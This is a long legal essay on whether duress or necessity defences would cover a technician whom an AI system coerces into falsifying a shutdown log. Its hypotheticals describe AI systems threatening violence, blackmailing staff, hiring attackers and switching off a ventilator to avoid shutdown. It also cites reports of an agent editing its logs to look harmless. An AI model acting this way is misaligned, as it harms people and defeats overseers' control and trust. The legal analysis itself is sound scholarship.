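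The Court of Appeal's *Batchelor, R v* (2013) sets out how immediate a threat must be to support a plea of duress. In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two teenage girls had lied in court after a group threatened to cut them up, and one of the group was watching from the public gallery. An appeal court had allowed them to plead duress because the attack could have come in the street that night. Lord Bingham thought this was wrong, since nobody could have carried out the threat in the courtroom. He also said the defence should have failed in two cases where the threatened harm was due the next day.

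American courts that require imminence can be just as strict. vLex's *§ 23.01 General Principles*, another textbook section, describes a Minnesota case in which armed men threatened a police informer before a trial, and someone nearly ran him over. He gave false evidence and could not plead duress, although he could have if he had reasonably feared being shot through the courthouse window. But courts occasionally treat a threat made days earlier as "ongoing".

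The technician would argue that the eight hours between the message and the deadline are irrelevant, because the attack was to follow as soon as the technician failed to comply, and at 04:55 the deadline was five minutes away. An older case gives this argument some support. In 2003, appeal judges found that a trial judge had been wrong to tell jurors to consider whether the defendant could have escaped earlier, according to a summary in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a bulletin for London defence solicitors.

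More recent cases favour the prosecution. In the Court of Appeal's *Khan, R. v* (2018), a man had agreed to sign for a parcel of heroin because his uncle said he would otherwise be shot. The trial judge measured the danger from when the nephew agreed to help, at least a week before anyone could have carried out the threat. It made no difference that violence might have followed at once if nobody had signed. The appeal judges called this approach sound, at least on the unusual facts. If the technician decided to obey at 21:15, an English court would probably measure the danger from that time, when hours still remained.

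In *Contento-Pachon*, by contrast, the threats had begun about three weeks before the flight. The trial judge thought they were not immediate, because they depended on a future refusal. The Ninth Circuit thought a jury could find otherwise, since Jorge had said he would have his courier watched throughout the journey and might have acted at once if the courier had refused. The same court later said in *United States v. Jose Angel Ureno-Mota* (1995) that a threat is immediate only if the harm is "impending", and it considered whether anyone was present to enforce the threat.

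An AI system is not physically present as a gunman is, but it can watch through a camera and contact someone who is there. How close the danger is therefore depends mainly on where the hired people are. If they have been outside the daughter's house since 21:00, the danger is already close, whatever the deadline.

### Whether there was a safe way out

The technician had eight hours to call the police, who needed 20 minutes to respond. On these facts alone, the English defence of duress fails. In *Batchelor*, a property developer claimed that armed men had forced him to raise money, which he did through a VAT fraud. He said they gave him a mobile phone, rang it almost every day and threatened at least once to have his children tortured. The Court of Appeal held that, even if this was true, he could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years.

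The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached a similar conclusion about a man named Berdy. He had spent several periods alone with his phone or out in public, and the threats against his distant family were vague. The technician's position is uncomfortably similar to Berdy's.

The technician needs a good reason for not calling. Contento-Pachon said that he had not gone to the police because he believed that traffickers were paying them. His other option was to leave his job and flee with his wife and small child to somewhere the traffickers could not reach. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury should decide whether either course was reasonable, and accepted that the evidence could also support a conviction. The dissenting judge pointed out that he had been away from the traffickers many times and could have sought help.

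An AI system that monitors the technician's phone could supply such a reason. Suppose it writes that it will detect any call and order the attack at once. The 05:00 deadline then matters much less, because calling the police could bring the attack forward. If the hired people are two minutes from the daughter, police 20 minutes away cannot stop them.

The technician would still have to explain why no other route was safe. An AI system that can read a company phone may not be able to hear a landline call or a conversation with a guard at the gate. In *Khan*, the defendant's lawyer argued that calling the police would have put the uncle and his children in danger, but the Court of Appeal found no evidence that the defendant himself had believed this. He had studied police procedure for four years, and when asked why he had not called the police, he replied that he did not know. A technician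 who did consider calling should therefore be ready to say so and explain why they decided against it.

The police can't arrest an AI system, but they could guard the daughter and arrest anyone who came to hurt her, and the company could disconnect the system. In *Hudson and Taylor*, the appeal judges were willing to distinguish between effective and ineffective police protection, but Lord Bingham later criticised the decision. An English court is unlikely to accept a general claim that the police could not have helped.

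The argument is stronger if disconnecting the AI system would not end the danger. The system might have a copy running elsewhere, or it might already have told the hired people to attack at 05:00 unless it cancelled the order, in which case switching it off could remove the only means of calling them off. The technician would need some evidence for believing this, such as a line in the message, and would need to explain why police protection for the daughter would still not have been enough.

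Robberies in which bank staff act while their families are held hostage show how much the presence of the threatener matters. In December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The officials went to work the next day as usual, then helped the gang remove about £26.5 million after closing time. They had spent hours among colleagues and telephones, but calling the police could have got their families killed. Prosecutors later accused one of the officials of taking part in the plot, but they abandoned the case in 2008 and the court acquitted him.

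The technician's case is much closer to this one if someone really is outside the daughter's house. The supposed victim also risks the same suspicion, since investigators will want to know whether they were in on the plan.

### Whether an ordinary person would have given in

The last test is similar under both versions. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* explains that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Most parents would probably falsify a log to prevent a serious attack on their child if they thought there was no other way. The answer would be less clear if the technician knew that the server was causing serious harm and that the company had ordered the shutdown to stop it.

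English law makes only limited allowance for a defendant's personal characteristics. The Crown Prosecution Service says that age and sex are usually the only relevant ones, although pregnancy, serious physical disability and recognised mental illness can also count. A technician would get no allowance for drinking on shift, or for being unusually easy to frighten without a recognised condition.

Public knowledge about AI systems will affect this test. A few years ago, a sensible person might have dismissed a threat from maintenance software. Someone who has read about AI agents hiring people and attacking a developer's reputation has more reason to take such a threat seriously. But the same knowledge may make it harder for people who work for an unknown agent to claim they could not have foreseen a threat.

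### What would change the result in case A

The table gives predictions of how the existing rules would apply to variations of case A. Each row changes only the fact stated, and the last column refers to the Code's wording, without New York's imminence requirement.

| Fact | England | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| The timetable as given, with no reason for failing to call the police | Fails, probably without reaching the jury | A jury may consider it, but the failure to call is damaging |
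| The message arrives at 04:50, so police could not reach the daughter until after 05:00 | Probably goes to the jury | Strong case |
| Hired people are outside the house, and the technician reasonably believes that any call for help will trigger the attack | Probably goes to the jury | Strong case |
| The attack is due next week | Fails | Possible, but there is more time to find help |
| The AI system threatens a slap | Fails | Possible, but a person of reasonable firmness might well refuse |
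| The technician knows that the AI system cannot contact or pay anyone | Fails | Fails |

The change to 04:50 is enough to save the English defence only if the technician had no quicker way to protect the daughter than going to the police station. If she was at home with another adult who could have taken her to a neighbour, a two-minute phone call to that adult might have been a safe way out.

### Who has to prove duress

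In England, once there is enough evidence to raise duress, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The rule in US federal courts can be much less favourable to the defendant. The US Supreme Court case *Dixon v. United States* (2006) concerned Keshia Dixon, who had bought guns while under indictment and given false information to get them. She said her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she refused.

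The US Supreme Court held that Dixon had to prove duress on the balance of probabilities. She knew that her statements were false and that buying the guns was illegal, so the prosecution had already proved the required state of mind. The Court also cited the traditional rule that a party should prove the facts it is best placed to know. The ruling concerned federal firearms offences, and states can set a different burden for their own crimes.

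The difference would matter if the technician's records were inconclusive. Suppose the evidence made it equally likely that the AI system had genuinely threatened the technician and that the technician had asked it to write the threat as cover. A jury following the rule in *Dixon* would convict. An English jury would have to acquit, because the prosecution would not have disproved duress.

The English rule that the prosecution must disprove duress protects defendants less than it seems to, because the judge can keep the defence from the jury. This happened in *Brandford*, *Batchelor* and *Khan*, and the appeal judges upheld the result each time. They said the test is whether any reasonable jury could decide that the prosecution had failed to disprove the defence. In *Brandford*, they warned judges to use this power cautiously, but a technician who had eight quiet hours and no explanation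 could still easily lose the defence this way.

The argument about private knowledge is also weaker when the threat is in writing. A spoken threat may leave no evidence except the defendant's own account, whereas the company may hold the AI system's messages, payments and activity logs. A court should treat those records with care too, because in the UK AI Security Institute's incident an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. If the records disappear, their loss harms the defendant more under the rule in *Dixon* than in England.

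### When earlier conduct costs the defence

A person who passes every test so far can still lose the defence if they exposed themselves to the threat, which is known as prior fault. In *Hasan*, the defendant had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. Her boyfriend had a reputation for violence and, according to the defendant, talked about people he had killed. He allegedly sent the defendant to commit a burglary with an armed man watching. The jury convicted, and the House of Lords ultimately upheld the conviction.

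Under Lord Bingham's strict rule, people who associate with criminals lose the defence if they knew, or ought to have known, that those criminals or their associates might use threats of violence to control them. They lose it even if they did not expect to be forced into crime. In the earlier case of *R v Sharp*, which the Crown Prosecution Service cites, the court had already denied the defence to people who voluntarily join a gang and so expose themselves to this kind of pressure.

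A defendant can lose the defence of duress by getting into debt with a drug dealer. In *Regina v Heath* (1999), a man owed money to a dealer, who sold the debt to someone else. The new creditor threatened him until he collected a consignment of drugs, and the court held that he had voluntarily exposed himself to the threat. In *Regina v Harmer* (2001), another man in debt to his supplier lost the defence although he said he had not foreseen being made to commit crimes. Both men had dealt with people who posed a foreseeable risk of violence.

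The Code's rule is more lenient. Defendants lose the defence if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where coercion was probable, meaning that they knew of the risk and disregarded it. If they were merely careless, they lose it only for crimes that require no more than carelessness. The federal test described in *Dixon* is stricter because a careless defendant can lose the defence to any crime, though coercion must still have been probable.

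Section 10.2(3) of Australia's federal Criminal Code is narrower. It removes the defence where the threat comes from, or on behalf of, a person with whom the defendant was voluntarily associating in order to carry out conduct of the same kind. Someone who joins a group to steal cars therefore loses the defence if the group forces them to steal another car, but may keep it if the group forces them to falsify a medical record.

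Brian Wells's case shows how much these rules depend on what happened beforehand. In August 2003, Wells, a pizza delivery driver in Erie, Pennsylvania, robbed a bank with a bomb locked around his neck. Police stopped him nearby, and the bomb exploded and killed him before the bomb squad arrived. If he had been forced into the robbery and had no part in planning it, few claims of duress would be stronger, because arresting the people who put the bomb on him would not have stopped it from exploding.

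Prosecutors said in 2007 that Wells had helped to plan the robbery and had expected the bomb to be fake. His family rejected this. He died, so no court had to decide whether he could plead duress. On the prosecutors' account, he would probably have lost the defence in England if he ought to have foreseen violence from the others. The Australian rule would also apply, because he had joined them to rob a bank and did rob one. However, his lawyers could have argued that he was no longer associating with them voluntarily once the bomb was real.

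Something similar could happen with an AI system. A technician might ask it to write a false threat as an alibi for taking its money, then discover that it had hired someone to carry the threat out. The technician would be in real danger, but through a plan they had joined. Whether they could still rely on duress would depend largely on whether they should have foreseen real violence when they agreed to the false threat.

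### Case D and paid work for an unknown agent

In Case D, the AI system threatens only to report the $500 photography job to the company. Being dismissed is not a violent harm, so the technician has no defence of duress under the Code or English law, regardless of any prior fault.

Suppose that the AI system also threatens to seriously injure the daughter, and that the technician has no time to get help. In England, whether the earlier payment matters would then depend on whether the technician ought to have foreseen threats of violence when taking the $500. According to New Law Journal's *R v Ali* (2008), the test is the foreseeable risk of violence, rather than the kind of activity the threatener is engaged in. A technician might well have suspected that the photographs would help a thief or a competitor, which is a good reason not to take them, but suspecting that is not the same as foreseeing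 an attack on a child.

A technician in 2026 could have read about models blackmailing fictional executives, and might have foreseen that an AI system would use the $500 favour against them. But none of the incidents described earlier involved a threat of violence against a real person, so the technician would probably keep the English defence and would have an even better case under the Code. The federal rule described in *Dixon* should not exclude the defence either, because coercion was not a probable result of taking the photographs.

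The Australian bar on the defence should not apply, because photographing labels and falsifying a log are different kinds of conduct. The case for excluding the defence would be stronger if the AI system had originally paid the technician to falsify another log. Even then, the provision refers to a "person", so it is uncertain whether it covers an AI system acting on its own.

Taking paid work from an unknown AI agent should not by itself cause someone to lose the defence. Many such jobs are harmless, and workers may not know that an AI system is behind them. Treating all these workers as having accepted the risk of violence would go well beyond *Hasan*, which was about known criminals.

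Warning signs change the position. A worker is much closer to the defendants in *Heath* and *Harmer* if they accept another job after learning that the agent has had someone beaten for refusing one, or if they know that a violent gang operates the agent. Brandford lost partly because she had stayed with her boyfriend through months of violence around him, when the Court of Appeal thought the risk of coercion was obvious. If the technician in case D had received a threat of violence after the first $500 job and then taken a second, they could lose the defence because of that later decision, even if taking the first job would not have ruled it out.

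## When the threat does not come from a person

So far, the discussion of case A has treated the AI system as if it were a person making a threat. This matters little in England, because a parallel defence covers dangers that nobody has threatened. It could decide the case in much of the United States, where textbooks state that duress requires a threat from a human being.

Case A is a poor test of that rule because people would carry out the attack. The ventilator case is a better one. The technician's father lives alone and breathes with a ventilator that his clinic can adjust over the internet. At 04:50, the AI system writes to the technician that it controls the ventilator and will switch it off at 05:00 unless the server is still running and the log shows it as off. The AI system has hired nobody, and nobody told it to make the threat. The technician has good reason to believe the message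 and no time to get help to the father.

### The human-source rule

According to vLex's *General Principles*, someone who breaks into a house to escape a rabid dog or a lightning storm may have a defence of necessity, but not of duress. Michigan Courts' guidance for judges similarly says that the pressure comes from another human being in duress and from "natural physical forces" in necessity. Because an AI system is neither, the Michigan wording, read literally, leaves the technician in the ventilator case with no defence, which is surely unintended.

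The US Supreme Court described the traditional distinction between duress and necessity in *United States v. Bailey* (1980), a case about prisoners who had escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C. A man who destroys a dike because someone threatens to kill him acts under duress. If he destroys it to save more valuable property from a flood, he acts out of necessity. The Court added that modern cases had blurred the distinction.

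In *Excuse*, Leo Katz quotes the Model Penal Code drafters' reason for keeping the distinction between human threats and natural dangers. They reasoned that if a person made the threat, the state can prosecute that person instead of the one who gave in, but if the danger was natural, excusing the defendant leaves nobody to prosecute.

Katz is not wholly satisfied with this answer. He imagines an escaped prisoner forcing a driver on a mountain road, at gunpoint, to run over a drunk man. A second driver does the same because his brakes have failed and his only alternative is to swerve into an abyss. Both must kill or die, but only the first could plead duress. Critics ask why having another culprit should affect whether the driver deserves punishment.

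The drafters' reason would group the ventilator case with natural threats, at least if no human was at fault in setting up the AI system. But the reason does not fit human threats very well either. A threat is still duress if the man who made it dies the next day or the police never identify him, even though the state will never prosecute him.

The rule also depends on whether a person is behind the threat, which the technician may have no way of knowing. Scott Shambaugh could not be sure that the agent that attacked him had acted alone, even after hearing from its operator, and the technician has only ten minutes. According to *Excuse*, a defendant who makes a reasonable mistake about a threat can probably still claim duress. A technician who reasonably believed the message came from a human hacker should therefore have the defence, while one who correctly guessed that no human was involved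 might not, though it is hard to see why the second deserves worse treatment.

One remedy would be to extend the excuse to dangers that don't come from a person. The main argument for this, given in vLex's *Situational Duress*, is that natural threats can be as compelling as human ones.

### The words of the Model Penal Code

Section 2.09 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) does not specify who must make the threat. Its key words are "unlawful force", and "person" refers only to the people in danger and to the person of reasonable firmness with whom the jury compares the defendant. New Jersey, whose law on false records would fit the technician's log entry, uses almost the same words in its duress statute, Justia's *Section 2C:2-9* (2023).

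It is unclear whether a machine's force can be "unlawful". Section 3.11(1) defines unlawful force as force used without the victim's consent that is either an offence or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). The definition also covers force that would be an offence or a tort but for a defence such as lack of intent, lack of mental capacity, youth or diplomatic status. It applies only to Article 3 of the Code, which covers self-defence and other justifications, while duress is in Article 2. A court would probably apply the definition to duress as well because the phrase is the same, but it would not have to.

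The list of defences is the best argument for allowing a plea of duress when the threat comes from an AI system. A small child with a gun or a man suffering from a delusion may be guilty of nothing, yet a threat from either can support the plea, because the attacker's guilt does not matter. If an AI system threatens to switch off a patient's ventilator to kill him, it threatens an act that would be a serious offence if a sane adult did it. If the only obstacle is that the system lacks the kind of mind the law requires, the list already allows for that.

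Another argument relies on the conduct of the people who ran the system. Because the definition includes torts, the force might be unlawful if a company carelessly gave an AI system access to medical devices, even if nobody had committed a crime. But the technician would then need evidence of the company's carelessness, which is unrelated to how frightening the message was.

The argument against treating a machine's force as unlawful is that only someone subject to the law can have a defence to it. The Code's general definitions, as Open Casebook reproduces them, count human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations as persons. A child or a diplomat is a person whom the law exempts from liability, but the criminal law never applied to the machine, so there is no offence to which a defence could apply. And if the absence of a mind were enough to make force unlawful,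 a rabid dog's bite would also be unlawful force.

The dog is a weaker example than it looks, because section 2.09 requires coercion as well as force, and a dog cannot demand a false log entry in return for ending its attack. An AI system can make that kind of demand, which makes it much more like a gunman than a storm. A court could therefore allow the defence for threats from AI systems without also allowing it for everyone who runs from an animal.

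The wording of local statutes may matter. The statute in New York State Senate's *Duress* requires unlawful "physical" force. The better view is that stopping someone's breathing through a command to a ventilator meets this requirement, though a prosecutor could argue that the command is not physical. The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary describes duress as pressure from "a third party", which suggests that its drafters had people in mind, but they were almost certainly not deciding whether to exclude software.

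Legal scholarship on robots offers little direct help. Hörnle's *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* lists questions for the field, including whether people may defend themselves against robots and whether robots could be victims of crime. The list does not include what happens when a robot coerces someone.

On the wording alone, the argument against the technician is slightly stronger in the ventilator case. But the purpose of the duress defence supports the technician, and American courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A judge could also avoid the question by considering necessity instead. Section 2.09(4) preserves that defence, and according to the explanatory note, the failure of one defence has no bearing on the other.

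### When a person is involved after all

The problem mostly disappears in case A, because the AI system threatens an assault by people it has hired, and their force would be unlawful on any reading. Carolina Academic Press's description of the Code's defence refers to force "by the coercer", but section 2.09 contains no such words, so the threat and the violence can come from different sources.

A prosecutor has a stronger argument in a state that follows the older common law, which requires the threat to have come from another person. The hired people may have threatened nobody, and may not know what the AI system is using them for. The technician would reply that the danger comes from those people and the AI system merely passed it on. In *Brandford*, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a threat can reach a defendant indirectly, which gives the technician some support, although the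 threat in that case started with a human being.

If the AI system was bluffing and had hired nobody, the threatened person's reasonable belief that there was a human attacker should still be enough for duress, as it is with other bluffs.

The directed variant, in which an engineer tells the AI system to threaten the technician's family, is simpler still. The engineer made the threat and used the AI system to deliver it. The technician had never heard of the engineer, but a threat can come from someone the victim does not know, as it does in an anonymous letter.

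Some cases fall between the directed variant and the ventilator case. An operator might give an AI system aggressive general instructions and then stop paying attention, as may have happened in Shambaugh's case. If such an agent threatened to stop a ventilator, the threat would be hard to attribute to the operator. The operator might still be liable for something, but the technician could not safely assume that the operator's involvement satisfied the human-source rule.

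### Necessity as the other route

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code does not limit where the danger can come from. It justifies conduct that the defendant believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the offence exists to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has already dealt with the situation or shown that it meant to exclude the defence.

The technician in the ventilator case meets this test easily, since a man's death is far worse than a false entry in an employer's log. Necessity would also justify the act rather than excuse it, so a colleague who knowingly lent a password to help would probably avoid liability as well.

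Necessity is harder to plead than duress in closer cases because it requires weighing the harms. Suppose the AI system threatened to break the father's arm, and the technician knew that the server was wiping the records of hundreds of hospital patients. A person of reasonable firmness might still give in to save a parent from injury, so a jury could consider duress. Necessity would probably fail, because the technician would have protected one person from injury by leaving many others in danger.

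Which harms to weigh is open to argument. Section 3.02 refers to the harm that "the law defining the offense" seeks to prevent. For the false log entry, that harm is deception, so on a narrow reading the damage done by the server does not count. A court is unlikely to read the section that narrowly if the technician knew about the damage and the false entry allowed it to continue.

Section 3.02 requires the defendant to believe that the act is necessary, but its requirement that the harm avoided be greater does not mention belief. A technician who honestly thought that a parent's broken arm mattered more than hundreds of patients' records would still lose on that point.

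A defendant's earlier fault limits necessity less than it limits duress. Under the Code, recklessness about the risk of coercion rules out duress for every offence, but it rules out necessity only for offences that a person can commit recklessly. New Jersey's offence of falsifying records requires a purpose to deceive or injure, so it cannot be committed recklessly. If the technician had recklessly gone on taking money from an agent with a record of violence, they could lose the defence of duress but keep necessity as a defence for the false entry.

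Not every state follows the Code. According to LibreTexts' *Necessity and Duress*, a textbook on Alaska's criminal law, about half the states have a necessity statute and the rest rely on common law. In Alaska, the defendant must have acted to prevent a significant evil, had no adequate alternative, and caused harm that was not out of proportion to the harm avoided.

The textbook reprints *Scharen v. State* (2011), in which a man who had been drinking left a warm bar to wait for his wife in their minivan. It was 18°F (about −8°C), so he started the engine to keep warm and fell asleep in the driver's seat. The Alaska court refused him a necessity defence to driving under the influence because he had created the danger himself and could have gone back inside.

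A necessity defense could fail if the AI system was bluffing. According to LibreTexts, necessity requires an actual emergency, not merely a perceived one. A court applying that rule would reject the defense if the AI system never had access to the ventilator, although a duress defense can still succeed if the defendant made a reasonable mistake. The rule may be stricter than the law even in Alaska, because the judges in *Scharen* considered the alternatives as the defendant reasonably perceived them.

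Under *Bailey*, both defences fail in US federal courts if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative to breaking the law. The prisoners in that case said they had fled fires, beatings and threats in the jail, but they stayed away for one to three and a half months. According to the summary of the rule in the US Department of Justice's *Defenses -- Duress*, an escaped prisoner must show a genuine effort to surrender once the pressure has lost its force.

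That requirement does not fit the technician's case exactly, because escape continues for as long as the prisoner is free, while the false entry is complete once it is made. A sensible technician would still correct the log and report the threat as soon as the father was safe, because saying nothing until an auditor found the entry would make any claim of compulsion much harder to believe.

In 2001 the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not enacted. In a federal case, the technician's lawyer would therefore plead duress as well as necessity, and ask the judge to treat the rule that the threat must come from a person as describing past cases, not limiting new ones.

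### Duress of circumstances in England

English judges developed duress of circumstances in driving cases. In *R v Conway*, a man drove recklessly because he thought two men were about to attack his passenger. The men were plain-clothes police officers. The judges held that fear of death or serious injury could be a defence. The Crown Prosecution Service quotes them as saying that whether it is "called duress or necessity does not matter".

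*R v Martin* is the most useful case for the technician. Martin had lost his licence when his wife threatened to kill herself unless he drove her son to work. The judges said that duress usually comes from the threats or violence "of another", but can equally come from "other objective dangers". They treated the wife's threat as duress of circumstances, although she was human and had demanded the crime. A demand for a particular crime therefore does not rule out duress of circumstances, so in the ventilator case an English court would not need to decide whether an AI system is "another".

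*Regina v Pommell* confirmed that the defence is not limited to driving. The defendant had a loaded gun and said he had taken it the previous evening from a man who was going to do damage with it. The appeal judges held that a jury should have considered his defence.

The fullest statement of the rules is in the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Mustafa Shakir Abdul-Hussain* (1998). A group of Shiite Muslims who had fled Iraq were living in Sudan and feared that the authorities would send them back to torture and probable death. Without anyone telling them to, they used plastic knives and imitation grenades to hijack an airliner, which eventually landed at Stansted, near London. The trial judge did not let the jury consider the defence, ruling that the hijacking was not a virtually spontaneous reaction to danger.

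The Court of Appeal quashed the hijacking convictions. It found no reason to distinguish the two forms of duress in their basic elements. It said that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have required her to wait for the Gestapo to knock on her door before she could rely on the defence. *Hasan* has since tightened the rules on timing, so a court today might be less generous to the hijackers. The technician in the ventilator case had ten minutes and no safe way out, and should satisfy the stricter rules too.

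Which form of duress applies can matter when the threatener does not say how to meet the demand. Under the rule in *R v Cole* (1994), the loan shark case, duress by threats is available only if the threatener named the crime. A judge may still apply this rule alongside other objections. In a passage published by The National Archives, the trial judge in *Batchelor* noted that the threats had not directed the defendant to commit the particular offence.

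Suppose the AI system had written only that the server must still be running at 05:00, and the false log entry had been the technician's idea. Duress by threats would be in doubt because the system would not have named a crime. The technician could still plead duress of circumstances if an accurate log would have led the company to switch the server off at once, because the false entry would then have been the way to keep the father alive.

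Cole himself tried this second route and failed because the connection between the danger and the robberies was not direct enough. The judges in *Abdul-Hussain* later doubted part of that reasoning, but the facts still show a limit of the defence. If the AI system demanded $5,000 and the technician robbed a shop to get it, an English court would probably reject both forms of the defence.

### Australia, Germany and the Rome Statute

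Australian common law also requires a demand. In *The King v Anna Rowan* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a woman accused of taking part in her partner's sexual abuse of their daughters, and held that a continuing threat could support duress. According to *The Australian common law of duress* (2024), the majority required a demand that the defendant commit the acts charged, but accepted that both the threat and the demand could be implied from the circumstances. A technician told only to keep the server running could argue that this instruction implied a demand to falsify the log.

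Australian common law is less clear about what defence is available when no person has made a threat. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Duress*, a guide for trial judges, cites *Rowan* as confirming that duress of circumstances is not part of the common law there. Brain, in *Rethinking the defence of duress*, writes that the court left open the possibility of recognising it in future, which is compatible with the guide's reading. A technician in the ventilator case would have to rely on necessity, or persuade a court that an AI system can make the kind of threat that ordinary duress requires.

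Australia's federal Criminal Code avoids most of this problem. The Attorney-General's Department's *Duress* explains that section 10.2 requires the defendant to reasonably believe that "a threat has been made" and will be carried out unless someone commits an offence. The section does not specify who must have made the threat. It refers to the threatener as a "person" only in the exclusion for people who associate with the threatener for criminal purposes.

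If a court still required the threat to come from a person, section 10.3 would cover the ventilator case as a sudden or extraordinary emergency. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Sudden or extraordinary emergency*, the defendant must reasonably believe that the emergency exists, that the offence is the only reasonable way to deal with it, and that the response is reasonable. The defence would therefore not fail just because the threat was a bluff. But the federal Code governs federal offences, and a false entry in a private company's log would more likely fall under state law.

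Sections 34 and 35 of the German Criminal Code require a present danger that cannot be averted in any other way, but they do not require a threat. Section 34 justifies an act that averts the danger if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a danger to life, limb or liberty from themselves, a relative or another person close to them. Either section could apply to the technician because the danger is to their father. If the AI system threatened a stranger's ventilator, only section 34 could apply.

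The German justification can be harder to establish when the threat comes from a person. Some German writers argue that a person who gives in to a threat takes the wrongdoer's side against an innocent victim, and so should have at most an excuse. This objection applies to case A, where hired attackers back the threat. It is weaker in the ventilator case, where there may be no human wrongdoer to side with. The dispute does not arise under section 35, which excuses the technician without approving of the act.

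The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers both kinds of danger in one defence. Article 31(1)(d) applies to a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, whether it comes from other people or from "other circumstances" beyond the defendant's control. The defendant must act necessarily and reasonably, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they want to avoid. The Court tries only the gravest international crimes, so it would never try the technician, but it might try a soldier whom an AI system coerced into a war crime.

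### Which route is open

These are predictions of how existing rules would apply. They assume that the false entry is an offence in each system and that the technician meets the other conditions, such as having no safe way out. For the Rome Statute, they assume an international crime instead of the false entry.

| System | Ventilator case: no human involved | Case A: hired attackers |
|---|---|---|
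| US states with the older common-law rule | Duress probably closed; necessity likely, unless the court limits it to natural forces | Duress probably open; necessity possible |
| Model Penal Code | Duress arguable; necessity open | Duress open; necessity open if leaving the server on does less harm than the attack would |
| England | Duress of circumstances open | Duress by threats open; duress of circumstances as a fallback |
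| Australian common law | Duress uncertain; necessity possible | Duress probably open |
| Australian federal Code | Duress probably open; emergency open | Duress open |
| Germany | Sections 34 and 35 open | Section 35 open; section 34 disputed |
| Rome Statute | Open, as a threat from other circumstances | Open, as a threat from other people |

The technician is most at risk of having no defence in a state that limits duress to human threats and necessity to natural forces. A court there would have to extend one of the two defences. Necessity is easier to extend, because the court in *Bailey* already acknowledged that the line between them has blurred, and it is enough when the harm avoided is a death and the harm done is only to a log entry. But necessity would not help a technician whom an AI system forced to do as much harm as it threatened. Only a wider rule on duress would protect that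 technician.

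## Blackmail and other threats short of violence

In Case B, the AI system threatens to reveal the technician's affair. AI models have often used this kind of pressure in tests. Even if the technician could prove the blackmail, they would have no defence of duress in England or under the Model Penal Code, because both limit the defence to violence.

### Where the line falls

The English rule that threats to property do not amount to duress is nearly three centuries old. Alexander MacGrowther, a tenant who joined the Jacobite rising of 1745, said that his landlord had threatened to burn the houses and drive off the cattle of anyone who refused. The court held that fear for property did not excuse treason.

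The Law Reform Commission repeats two modern examples that Lord Simon gave in *Lynch*. In one, a man is told that his house will be burnt down unless he keeps watch during a crime. In the other, a fugitive threatens to bankrupt a man's son unless the man drives him to the airport. Neither man could plead duress under the present rule. Lord Simon was in the minority in *Lynch*, but later judges have accepted his view that threats to property are not enough for duress.

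In *R v Singh* (1973), the Court of Appeal held that a threat to the defendant's reputation was not duress. Accounts of the case usually say the threat was to expose the defendant's adultery, which makes it very close to case B.

In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a man accused of importing cocaine said he had faced death threats, money troubles and the exposure of his homosexuality. The court accepted that the death threats need not have been his only reason for the crime, but the other pressures could not amount to duress by themselves. If the AI system in case B also threatened to have the technician killed, a jury could consider duress even though the technician was also worried about the marriage.

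English judges are reluctant to extend duress beyond threats of death or serious injury, even to threats that seem much worse than exposure. *Dao & Ors v R* (2012), a Court of Appeal case, began when police broke into a cannabis factory in London and found three Vietnamese people. The three said they had come to clean the building and had then been threatened and locked in. Their lawyer argued that a threat of imprisonment should be enough for duress.

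The judges dismissed the appeal on the facts. The police had found a key to the door, plenty of food and a small shrine, and one defendant was phoning a friend about her imminent arrest. The judges gave only a provisional view on the legal question, but they were "strongly disinclined" to accept that a threat of imprisonment is enough for duress without a threat of death or serious injury. If that view is right, a threat to expose an affair would not be enough either.

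The Model Penal Code's requirement of force against a person leads to the same result, since an email to a spouse is not force.

A threat of exposure could still put someone in physical danger. Suppose the technician's spouse has put them in hospital before, and the AI system has found this in their emails. The system needs only to threaten to tell the spouse, because the technician can foresee what would follow. In England, the technician could try to plead duress of circumstances, since they would be in danger of serious injury. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the technician would have to explain why leaving home or calling the police would not have kept them safe.

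### Whether the line is in the right place

In *Dao*, the judges said openly that they would put practical policy ahead of strict logic. They were concerned partly about proof, because a wider defence would give the prosecution more claims of duress to disprove.

This is a reason to have some limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be violence, because a death threat is just as easy to invent. Blackmail may even be harder to invent, because the technician would have to show that there was a secret, and could hardly do that without revealing it in court. In case B there should also be a saved message.

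The judges also repeated Lord Simon's warning about creating a "charter for terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers". Collecting secrets costs less than hiring attackers, so a gang could more easily give its helpers an excuse if blackmail counted as duress.

A better reason for the rule is that the crime usually harms someone else. The Law Reform Commission argues that because this victim is innocent, society can expect people to resist threats below a certain level. Unlike a hostage, a blackmailed person can also remove the threat. The technician could tell the spouse before the AI system does, accepting much of the harm but leaving the system with nothing to threaten.

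Exposure can nevertheless end a marriage or a career, and some people have killed themselves because of it. Many would rather suffer a broken arm. The Commission accepts that death or serious injury may not be the worst danger, although its example is torture rather than disgrace. The present rule makes little sense as a ranking of harms, but it is easier to defend as a judgment about which harms people must bear rather than pass on to someone else.

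That argument for the rule works well for serious crimes but rather badly for small ones. The father in Lord Simon's example would be guilty for driving to the airport, although many people would do the same to save a son from bankruptcy. The Commission considered a test of proportion, which would compare the threat with the crime and let a jury add threats together, such as a threat of injury and a threat to reveal a disreputable past.

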